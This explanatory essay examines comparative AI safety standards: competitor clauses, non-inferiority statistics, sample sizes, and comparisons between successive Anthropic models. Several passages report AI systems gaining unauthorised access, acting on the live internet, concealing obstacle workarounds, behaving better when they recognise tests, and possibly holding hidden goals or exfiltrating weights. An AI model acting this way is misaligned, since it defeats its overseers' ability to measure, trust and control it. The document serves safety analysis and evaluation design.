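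Williams and colleagues also think attackers probably gain something from combining models, and cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). An attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw in a program and another's to write the code that exploits it. If the second company weakens its safeguards because the first has already done so, the attacker can do both. Yet each company could correctly find that the two models, used separately, are about equally dangerous.

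A company that lowers its safety standards can increase total harm even if they stay higher than a competitor's, because accidental harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to 3 in every million of them each year, or 30 people. A more careful company has 100 million users and a rate of 1 in a million, or 100 people. If the careful company lets its rate rise to 2.9 in a million, it harms 290 people a year, and the two companies' total rises from 130 to 320. Its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's, so it would meet that part of OpenAI's clause even though total harm more than doubled. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk would have to rule out the increase.

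The argument is weakest for models that escape human control. Each poorly controlled model adds another chance of disaster, whether or not attackers prefer it to the others. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, making them harder to control than any one alone. So a company that relies on a competitor clause would need a separate argument for each kind of risk, because a good argument about bioterrorism would not justify weaker controls on a model that might act on its own.

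### Whether one more developer adds little

The same reasoning can justify building a dangerous model at all. In the previous section's example of three developers racing to build a lethal AI, with a 90% chance that the winner gets safety wrong, the third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk. That small figure depends on how likely each developer is to succeed:

| | Each has an 80% chance of building it | Each has a 1% chance of building it |
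|---|---|---|
| Risk with one developer | 72% | 0.90% |
| Risk with two | 86.4% | 1.79% |
| Risk with three | 89.3% | 2.67% |
| Added by the third | 2.9 points | 0.88 points |
| Third developer's share of the total | 3% | 33% |

If p is each developer's chance of success, the nth developer adds 0.9 × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the risk of catastrophe, because it changes the outcome only if all the others fail. When p is small, the others usually fail, and the third developer accounts for about a third of the risk. When p is large, someone else would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. The share of the risk that a developer can claim to add therefore falls as the total risk rises.

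The calculation also assumes that the third developer has no effect on the other two. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance of getting safety wrong rises from 90% to 95%, total risk rises to 94.2%, which is 7.8 points above the 86.4% risk from the other two. But an additional developer makes less difference if all the developers succeed or fail at safety together, as they may when they use similar technology.

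A developer might answer that it joined the race to make a good outcome more likely, as Anthropic does when it argues that careful developers need to stay at the frontier. In the same model, if the third developer has a 40% chance of getting safety right, the others have 10%, and each is equally likely to finish first, the average chance of failure falls to 80%. Total risk with three developers is then 79.4%, 7 points lower than with two. This benefit comes entirely from the third developer being safer than its rivals. If it lowers its safeguards until it is no safer than they are, the risk rises to 89.3%. A company that justifies its existence this way therefore has an especially strong reason not to use a competitor clause.

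None of these comparisons includes all three developers stopping together, which would reduce the risk to zero. Each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed, so each can correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy and proposes outside oversight of all frontier developers as the best solution.

### Race to the bottom and liability

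Strong safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks its most capable models for concerning activity, adds about 20% to the computing required. A competitor without such monitoring can spend the money on improving its product instead. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies have this disadvantage in mind, although no framework openly gives it as a reason. They also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early investment prepares a company for later regulation.

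Under competitive pressure, a single company that abandons its safeguards can quickly lead others to lower theirs. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, which limits the fall but still allows its safeguards to drop to just above those of the worst competitor. Companies can also lower the standard further than anyone intended if they misjudge each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies begin with safeguards of strength 100, and each in turn matches what it believes the other has, but underestimates it by 10%. The first drops to 90, the second to 81, and the first then to about 73.

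A company that lowers its safeguards may also find it harder to defend itself in court. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the operators of asbestos mines. A worker is employed at five mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each operator can argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Meta's definition of a critical model is in effect a but-for test, and the argument that one more developer adds little risk relies on the same reasoning.

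Williams and colleagues consider this a real legal risk in principle, though they did not do a full legal analysis. The risk may be greatest for a company that recognised a danger, added safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI requires itself to acknowledge such a decision publicly, which would make the decision more transparent but also give an injured person's lawyers evidence that the company knew of the danger.

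## Testing statistically that a new model is no worse

A company that promises not to increase risk meaningfully, as OpenAI does, needs a way to find out whether a new model increases it. If the company runs the old and new models on the same prompts and finds no statistically significant difference, that doesn't show they are equally safe, because a small test can easily miss a large difference.

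*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on two versions of the same 300 harmful requests. The model complied with 2 requests in their baseline form and 7 in an altered form. Its rate of harmful compliance more than tripled, from 0.67% to 2.33%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the outcome changed and checks whether the changes are more lopsided than coin tosses would be. The lowest possible p-value, if only five outcomes changed and all for the worse, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. That is above the usual 5% cut-off even before the researchers' correction for making 30 comparisons. The data are also compatible with an increase of roughly 3 percentage points.

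An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference until the data show one. With less data, the test is less likely to detect a real difference, so a developer can more easily meet a standard of "no significant difference" by running a small test. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), equivalence testing shifts the burden of proof, so that researchers must demonstrate similarity.

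### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse and asks the developer to disprove it. If p is a model's true rate of harmful responses and δ is the margin, the null hypothesis is

p(new) − p(reference) ≥ δ

The assessor calculates a confidence interval for the difference and accepts the new model only if the upper bound is below δ. For a 5% one-sided error rate, the assessor uses a 90% interval, so a model that is worse by exactly δ has a 5% chance of passing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally uses a 95% interval for drugs, which reduces that chance to 2.5%.

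Here are four possible results with a margin of one percentage point:

| Estimated increase | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | No significant difference | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Significantly worse | Pass |
| 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Significantly worse | Fail |

The model in the second row may be safe, but its developer has not collected enough data to show it. The model in the third row passes even though it is clearly worse than the reference, because "non-inferior" means only that the new model is not worse by as much as the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes the same case for drugs.

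An equivalence test adds a lower limit, so a product also fails if it is too much better. Regulators use one for generic drugs, with limits of 80% and 125%. A safety rule needs only the upper limit, because a safer model is acceptable.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models, mostly to check versions of the same model that need less computing. *SafeStart* (2026) concerns models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, some of which operators can leave out to save computing. Using fewer experts significantly increased harmful responses in two of five such models, each under one type of attack, and reduced them in two others, so an assessor could not have predicted the direction from the kind of change. *SafeStart* proposes a remedy and counts a model with the remedy as non-inferior to the original if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in harmful responses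 is below 3 points.

### How drug regulators set the margin

Doctors cannot ethically give a placebo to patients with a life-threatening illness when an effective treatment exists. Drug companies therefore often compare a new drug with an existing one, and the FDA sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the new drug is less effective than the existing one by less than M1, it is still better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1.

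The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the existing drug streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower 95% bound of 2.1 points. The FDA used the cautious figure of 2.1 as M1. It then required a new drug to preserve at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in mortality that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

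Unlike M1, which comes from data, M2 is a matter of judgement. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to this in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft and asked that beating M1 be enough. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that companies considered M2 vague and subjective, and that the final version did not redefine it.

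Copying this method for AI safeguards could produce a very lenient margin. Suppose a model without refusal training answers 40% of dangerous requests and the reference model, which has been trained to refuse, answers 2%. The training reduces the rate by 38 percentage points, so a new model that preserved half of that reduction could answer 21% of dangerous requests.

The FDA's guidance covers only the effectiveness of drugs. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers safety, and bases a safety margin on an acceptable increase in risk. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, the EMA wants the company to say so rather than choose a margin it can achieve. The two regulators differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a larger M2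 if a drug proves to have an important advantage, but the EMA does not let companies use expected advantages to justify a wider margin in advance. AI developers would face the same question if they wanted a wider margin because their new model will be more useful.

Setting an acceptable margin for AI requires estimating absolute harm. If people make N dangerous requests a year and each harmful answer has a probability h of causing a serious injury, then raising the share of requests the model answers by δ causes an expected N × h × δ more injuries a year. With a million requests and h at 1 in 100,000, a margin of one percentage point allows one extra injury every ten years. If h is 1 in 1,000, the same margin allows ten a year. Nobody has a good estimate of h for catastrophic misuse, so comparative standards don't avoid the difficulty of estimating absolute harm, even though that difficulty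 is what made them attractive.

AI researchers have mostly chosen margins by other means. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points, which its authors considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points to check whether compression makes models worse at programming. This is less than 5.2 points, the smallest gain from replacing a model with 3 billion parameters with one with 7 billion. Neither margin is based on an amount of harm.

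A margin also loses much of its value if researchers choose it after seeing the results. In *PRISM* (2026), all five comparisons in one analysis fell within a margin of 7 points, but a reviewer had suggested that margin after the researchers inspected the main outcomes, and they labelled the analysis exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated margins from its own data and used them only to state which effects it could rule out, not as proof of equivalence.

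Most developers of compressed models appear to state no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims, drawn from research papers, model documentation and vendors' pages, that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or with the item-by-item results needed to check the claim.

### How many prompts a test needs

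The number of prompts depends mainly on the margin. If both models have a true harmful-response rate of p and each answers n separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The margin must be z₁ + z₂ times this standard error, where z₁ reflects the chance of accepting a model that is worse by δ and z₂ the chance of accepting one that is equally safe (the test's power). Solving for n gives

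n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ²

For a 5% one-sided error rate, z₁ is 1.645, and for 90% power, z₂ is 1.282. The square of their sum is 8.56. With a harmful-response rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 8.56 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 3,360 prompts per model.

| Reference model's rate | Margin | True increase | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 0 | 3,360 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 0 | 13,400 |
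| 2% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 15,100 |
| 2% | 1 point | −0.5 points | 1,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1.7 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts the test needs. A model that is slightly worse than the reference, but still within the margin, also needs a much larger test, because its true increase is closer to the limit. A model that is safer than the reference needs far fewer prompts, which gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards instead of only matching the old ones.

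The last row shows how hard it is to compare rare behaviours. A developer could generate 1.7 million answers from each model, but only about 17 per model would be harmful, and a person or an automated judge would have to find them. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, it would raise about 1,700 false alarms per model. Even if this error rate were the same for both models, the added noise would increase the number of prompts required to about 170 million, unless people checked the flagged answers. Automated judges can be much less accurate than this. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), a larger model checked the answers that a smaller one had judged harmful and agreed on only 74% of them.

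The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a tester writes 336 requests in ten wordings each, the resulting 3,360 prompts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same request, the set provides only as much information as about 610 independent prompts. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for such clustered data.

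### What pairing the prompts saves

A developer can often manage with fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones. If some requests are hard to refuse, both models may fail on them, and those shared failures do not affect the difference. All that matters is d, the share of prompts on which one model gives a harmful answer and the other does not. For two equally safe models, the formula becomes

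n = (z₁ + z₂)² · d/δ²

If two models each give harmful answers to 2% of prompts but disagree on only 1%, a paired test, which gives both models the same prompts, needs about 860 prompts, compared with 3,360 for an unpaired test. If their failures are unrelated, the models disagree on 3.92% of prompts (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), and pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

Singh estimated these savings from 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Pairing typically reduced the number of test items needed by a factor of 4.2. The factor ranged from 2.3 on a set of school mathematics problems to 14.7 on a test of reasoning about stories. Singh planned for 80% power, but the formula gives that power only for a one-sided test. If the two models are truly equal, a two-sided equivalence test needs about 1.4 times as many items to reach it.

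Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts that need labelling. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), human labellers look only at prompts where the old and new versions give different final answers, since identical answers cannot change the difference in accuracy. This helps most with short-answer questions, because two long replies to a dangerous request will rarely be identical, even if they are equally harmful.

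Comparing answers question by question also shows differences that can't be seen in the overall rates. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. The overall scores were identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. Such swaps could matter a great deal in a safety test. A new model might refuse 20 requests for malware that the old one answered and answer 20 questions about pathogens that the old one refused, which would leave its overall refusal rate unchanged.

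Pairing probably saves much less when a company releases an entirely new generation of models. Mitra attacked three generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with prompts that a program had evolved to defeat each one. Prompts evolved against one generation succeeded against another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so the generations seem to have largely different weaknesses. The newer model was not always safer, since attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Mitra ran each experiment only three times and did not claim the differences were significant.

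### Tests that make unlike models look alike

Even a very large test proves little if it could not have detected a difference. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a difference "assay sensitivity". If the existing drug does not work in a trial, a useless new drug will look just as good. Careless work, such as not checking that patients take their medicine, also tends to make two drugs look more alike. Carelessness can therefore help a company pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas it usually hurts the company in a trial meant to show that a drug is better.

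An AI test loses sensitivity when it is saturated, with both models scoring close to 0% or 100%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight frontier models, which all scored at the top of its scale, were equivalent within 5 points on 62 questions. Such a result cannot show which model would do better on harder questions. Anthropic had a similar problem when its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge.

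Weak elicitation, in which testers do too little to draw out what a model can do, has the same effect. Suppose two models each answer 1% of blunt requests for dangerous information, but a persistent attacker can get answers to 5% of requests from the old model and 20% from the new one. A test that uses only blunt requests will show no difference.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use. The new model gives them 10% of the time in ordinary use, but it recognises 80% of test prompts and gives no harmful answers to those. Its measured rate is 10% × 20%, or 2%, so it appears as safe as the reference. Testing with more prompts would not correct this error and would make the assessor more confident in the wrong result.

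In medicine, the best way to check whether a trial can tell an effective drug from an ineffective one is to include a third group of patients who receive a placebo. AI developers can include a third model without harming any patients. For example, they could weaken the reference model's safeguards and discard the test if it fails to show that this version is more dangerous. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language model designs, includes a similar control. Several designs performed almost equally well, so the researchers added one that performed differently, and their measure clearly distinguished it. But a control can only show that a test detects the kind of difference the control has. Testing a weakened model that doesn't try to hide its behaviour would not show whether the test can catch a model that does.

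Developers also need to test both models under the same conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* examines how safety scores change when the same model runs inside different scaffolds, programs that let it use tools or divide up a task. On a test of social bias, one scaffold changed the score by only 0.2 points, but two others lowered it by about 8. Across all the tests, only 4 of 12 comparisons were equivalent within 2 points. Scoring can matter even more. Singh raised a model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the program that extracted the final answers from its text. A developer who compares a new model with old published scores may therefore be measuring a change in the test. Running the reference model again alongside the new one is safer, but this is impossible if its developer no longer provides access to it.

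Equivalence is easiest to show when a change should hardly affect the model's answers. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studies a technique that speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text. Of 27 comparisons on safety and capability tests, 25 were equivalent within 3 points. The other two failed the equivalence test despite an observed difference of zero, but their scores were at the top of the scale, where the approximate formula for the interval is unreliable.

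### When every measure must pass

A frontier model can be no worse at resisting requests for malware but much worse at resisting questions about pathogens. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found that measures of general quality can also miss a loss of safety when developers compress a model. A cautious rule therefore requires a new model to pass a separate test for every important risk, much as the EU's code of practice compares models on every relevant benchmark.

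Requiring every test to pass does not increase the chance of accepting a dangerous model. If the new model is unacceptably worse on one of ten measures, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and having to pass the other nine cannot raise its chance of acceptance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues in the same way for the two halves of an equivalence test that the probability of both events cannot exceed the probability of either.

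Requiring a model to pass every test makes it harder for developers of safe models to show that their models are no worse. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a model that is equally safe on all ten measures has only a 35% chance of passing them all (0.9¹⁰). For a 90% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 99% power. In the example with a 2% harmful-response rate, that requires roughly 6,100 unpaired prompts per model for each measure, almost twice as many as before. If a developer instead combines the measures into one average, a large improvement on one risk could hide a serious deterioration on another.

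If passing one test is enough, a model that is worse by exactly δ on all ten measures has a 40% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so a developer who can choose which result to publish will often have a reassuring one. *PRISM* allowed for this by giving each of its five equivalence claims a 1% error rate instead of 5%. The same problem arises with repeated attempts. If a company tests ten versions of a model and each is worse by exactly δ, there is again a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Limiting the number of attempts, or testing the chosen version again on new prompts, would prevent this. Neither would stop small accepted losses from adding up from one version to the next, a danger that *TAME* (2026) demonstrates with successive edits to a model's instructions.

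### Comparisons without known right answers

The tests so far assume that someone can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from CSIRO, proposes a pattern for safety cases where nobody knows which answers are correct. The developer claims that the new system is at least as safe as a comparator and supports this with indirect measures of the system's consistency, its capability, and its performance in structured contests against people or other systems. The developer combines these measures into one index and shows that the increase in risk is no more than δ at a stated level of confidence. The developer must also justify the choice of comparator.

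The paper applies the pattern to an example, bid evaluation, in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers. The developers did not train the system on past decisions, because it could then have agreed with people just by copying them. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one person and GPT-4o were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The paper sets δ at 5% and concludes that the system passes because 2.8% is less than 5%.

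That calculation compares the margin with the wrong number. In a non-inferiority test, δ limits the difference between the two rates, and the observed difference here is −0.2 points. If each rate is a share of 200 independent cases, the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is about 2.6 points. The system would pass a correct test with a 5-point margin, but that margin would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. With a one-point margin, it would fail because the sample is too small. For systems that change over time, the same paper accepts an update if there is "no statistically significant degradation", a criterion that a developer could meet more easily by running a smaller test.

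Chen and colleagues, also at CSIRO, set out a fuller procedure in their MARIA framework. They divide risk into separate dimensions, including safety, security, fairness and privacy, and subtract the old system's value on each from the new one's. Because these values are hard to observe, assessors use the same three kinds of indirect measure. They might run a system repeatedly on the same input, reword the input, or have two systems try to persuade each other. One system dominates another if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the assessor declares the systems incomparable and states what further tests might resolve the conflict.

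This rule prevents an average from hiding a bad result, but it includes no margin. If two systems are equal on nine independent dimensions, chance will make the new one look worse on at least one more than 99% of the time (1 − 1/2⁹). Chen and colleagues' scoring method also treats higher performance as better, even though they assume that a more capable system can do more harm if nobody controls it.

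Their case study also concerns the review of applications, but covers only the first two of the framework's four phases. The AI system gave stable scores when it assessed the same application ten times. It agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and there were signs that it might favour large vendors. It also made it possible for applicants to hide instructions to the AI in their documents. The study assumes that any new kinds of risk will not overwhelm existing safeguards, but an assessor would want evidence of that before the system was deployed.

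### Replacing a system with one believed to be better

Engineers often have good reasons to believe that a replacement is no worse, even before they test it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much this belief can justify. They considered software that must respond when called on, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and measured reliability by the probability that the software fails on a given call. They noted that French railway law and US medical device rules both rely on the idea that a new system is no worse than an old one, but that nobody seemed to have formally defined it.

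Suppose engineers know that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the new system fails once in 1,000 demands if they are right and every time if they are wrong. The new system's expected probability of failure is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, which is about a hundred times the old system's rate.

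Testing quickly rules out a system that fails every time. In the next table, the engineers are only 99% sure that the old system fails no more than 10 times in 10,000 demands. The last two columns give the new system's expected failures per 10,000 demands in the worst case consistent with the engineers' beliefs.

| Tests passed without a failure | 90% confident that the new system is no worse | Certain that it is no worse |
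|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,109 | 110 |
| 10 | 51 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

A thousand successful tests bring the expected rate close to the limit the engineers believe the old system meets, but further tests cannot bring it below that limit. To claim a lower rate, the engineers need stronger knowledge of the old system, such as a good reason to think it might have no faults.

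Littlewood and colleagues also warned that a seemingly cautious shortcut can give too optimistic an estimate of a new system's failure rate. An engineer who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might apply all the beliefs about the old system's failure rate to the new one, then update them with test results. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the new system passes 10,000 tests, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about 0.8 in 10,000, but the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three times the shortcut's figure.

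The shortcut fails because an improvement may turn a terrible system into a mediocre one. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one has a much better chance of passing them all. Passing is therefore weaker evidence that a system is very good when the alternative is that it is mediocre rather than terrible. The engineer is right that the new system is no worse, but by taking the shortcut overestimates how much each successful test shows.

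For AI models, these results apply most naturally to rare disasters, since a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time will soon fail a test. The results also assume that the new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment. This is reasonable for a replacement reactor shutdown system, but a new frontier model usually attracts new uses, which its tests may not represent.

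## Models with capabilities their predecessors lacked

A non-inferiority test needs a task that both models can attempt. Suppose the old model cannot break into a well-defended company network and the new one can. The old model's rate of successful break-ins would be zero whether or not its developer had trained it to refuse, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a more skilled model would agree to try, or how much damage would follow. In clinical trial terms, the two models have no useful endpoint in common for this ability, meaning no outcome that researchers could usefully measure in both.

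A new model can be more dangerous than its predecessor even when both refuse harmful requests at the same rate. If both answer 2% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the old model's answers may be too muddled to use, while the new model's are good enough to follow.

Some of the comparison can survive. Let S be the risk from abilities that both models have, and A the risk from abilities that only the new one has. If the two simply add up,

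R(new) − R(reference) = [S(new) − S(reference)] + A

Shared errors can still cancel inside the brackets, but A has no matching term to offset its errors, so assessors must estimate it in absolute terms. The formula can also understate the risk, because a new ability can make an existing tendency more dangerous. For example, a model that occasionally ignores restrictions does more damage once it is good at hacking.

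### Fewer harmful actions, more harm

A model's expected harm over a year is a product of three factors:

H = N × r × h

N is the number of tasks it attempts, r is the share of tasks on which it takes a harmful action, and h is the average harm per harmful action. The statistical tests in the previous section compare only r. Suppose r halves in a new model, but people give it ten times as many tasks and each harmful action does three times the damage:

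| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Rate of harmful actions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful actions per year | 100 | 500 | × 5 |
| Harm per harmful action | $1,000 | $3,000 | × 3 |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $1.5 million | × 15 |

A large enough test would show that the new model is significantly safer per task, but its expected harm is 15 times higher. To keep expected harm from rising, the developer would have to cut the rate of harmful actions by a factor of 30, to 1 in 300,000.

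How bad this is depends on what the model's extra work replaces. Suppose people used to do the other 9 million tasks, and their mistakes cost an average of 20 cents per task. The total harm was $1.9 million a year before the new model, and it falls to $1.5 million when the model takes over all the tasks. That is a good defence for ordinary mistakes, but a poor one for dangers that human workers hardly pose, such as thousands of copies of one model sharing the same hidden fault.

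The average harm is the hardest factor to measure, because rare disasters can dominate it. If one harmful action in 10,000 causes $100 million of damage, the new model's average rises from $3,000 to about $13,000, and its expected harm to about $6.5 million a year. With 500 harmful actions a year, such a disaster would happen only about once every 20 years. The developer would probably replace the model long before then, without learning that these disasters accounted for most of its expected harm.

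### Better behaved but riskier

Anthropic reached a similar result for a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. An aligned model has goals and behaviour that match what its developer intends. In the quoted passage, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but says it believes the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

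Anthropic explained this with an analogy, included in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the experienced guide can take them on much harder climbs.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assesses how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It considers six routes to serious harm, including poisoning the training data of future models and copying model weights to an outside server. A model that behaves better is less likely to attempt harm, but its attempts are more likely to succeed if it is also better at hacking. Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at working around restrictions, and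 people let it work with less supervision.

The model was also known to occasionally ignore instructions and common sense to get past technical obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs, it was dishonest about doing this or tried to make it harder to notice. At that rate, a billion outputs could still include almost 2,000 such cases.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models. A comparative rule that allowed no increase in risk would have ruled out the release. An absolute limit set at "very low" would have allowed it, as would a rule that compared only the models' behaviour. Anthropic added that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier still, so its safeguards had to improve faster. A rule that lets a developer reuse its old safeguards for a more capable model would not account for the added risk.

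Later assessments show how much the result of a comparison depends on the reference model. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Sonnet is a less capable line than Opus or Mythos, and the new model was not more capable than Anthropic's best models.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one works best when the two differ little. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 also showed no new worrying tendencies, and its ability to act covertly did not reduce Anthropic's confidence. This argument is reasonable, but a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task. The argument also depends on Fable 5's rating being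 correct.

That rating soon came into doubt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside contractor's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated alignment risk as low instead of very low, a change Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Because Anthropic had used Fable 5 as a reference for Opus 5, the new doubts about Fable 5 also weakened the case for Opus 5.

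### What a predecessor's record can show

Developers often have extensive experience with their earlier models and may use it as evidence about the next one. Anthropic set out what it called a continuity argument in its assessment of Mythos Preview. Its earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide harmful goals reliably across a huge number of conversations, so Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if they had such goals. It saw none. Its training methods therefore probably tend to produce models without such goals, and the next model, trained in much the same way, probably lacks them too.

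The argument weakens as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training gives a model harmful goals. A weak model with such goals would reveal them 95% of the time, but a strong one only half the time. Suppose also that harmless models never raise a false alarm. If a weak model shows no warning signs, the chance that it has harmful goals falls to about 0.3%. If a strong model shows none, the chance is about 2.6%, nearly ten times as high.

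Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight than before because the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. It also had less confidence in its experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Those experiments had found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment, but they used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still uses experience with earlier models to support the claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists among the limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

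Some new abilities also distort the tests used to make the comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) discussed how often recent models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal workings indicated that this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. If recognition always prevents bad behaviour, and both models behave badly in the same share of all transcripts, then the newer model's rate is 14% higher in the transcripts where recognition did not shape a choice (0.65 / 0.57 = 1.14). The real effect could be much smaller, but cheema complained that Anthropic published little or no estimate of it.

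### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic cited a comparison with an earlier model as a reason to add safeguards. Its policy at the time required stronger protection, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required this protection if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so the burden of proof lay with the developer, as in a non-inferiority test.

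Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, but this did not give enough reassurance about Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The conclusion about Sonnet 3.7 did give enough reassurance about Claude Sonnet 4, which improved on it more modestly and which Anthropic did not think approached the threshold.

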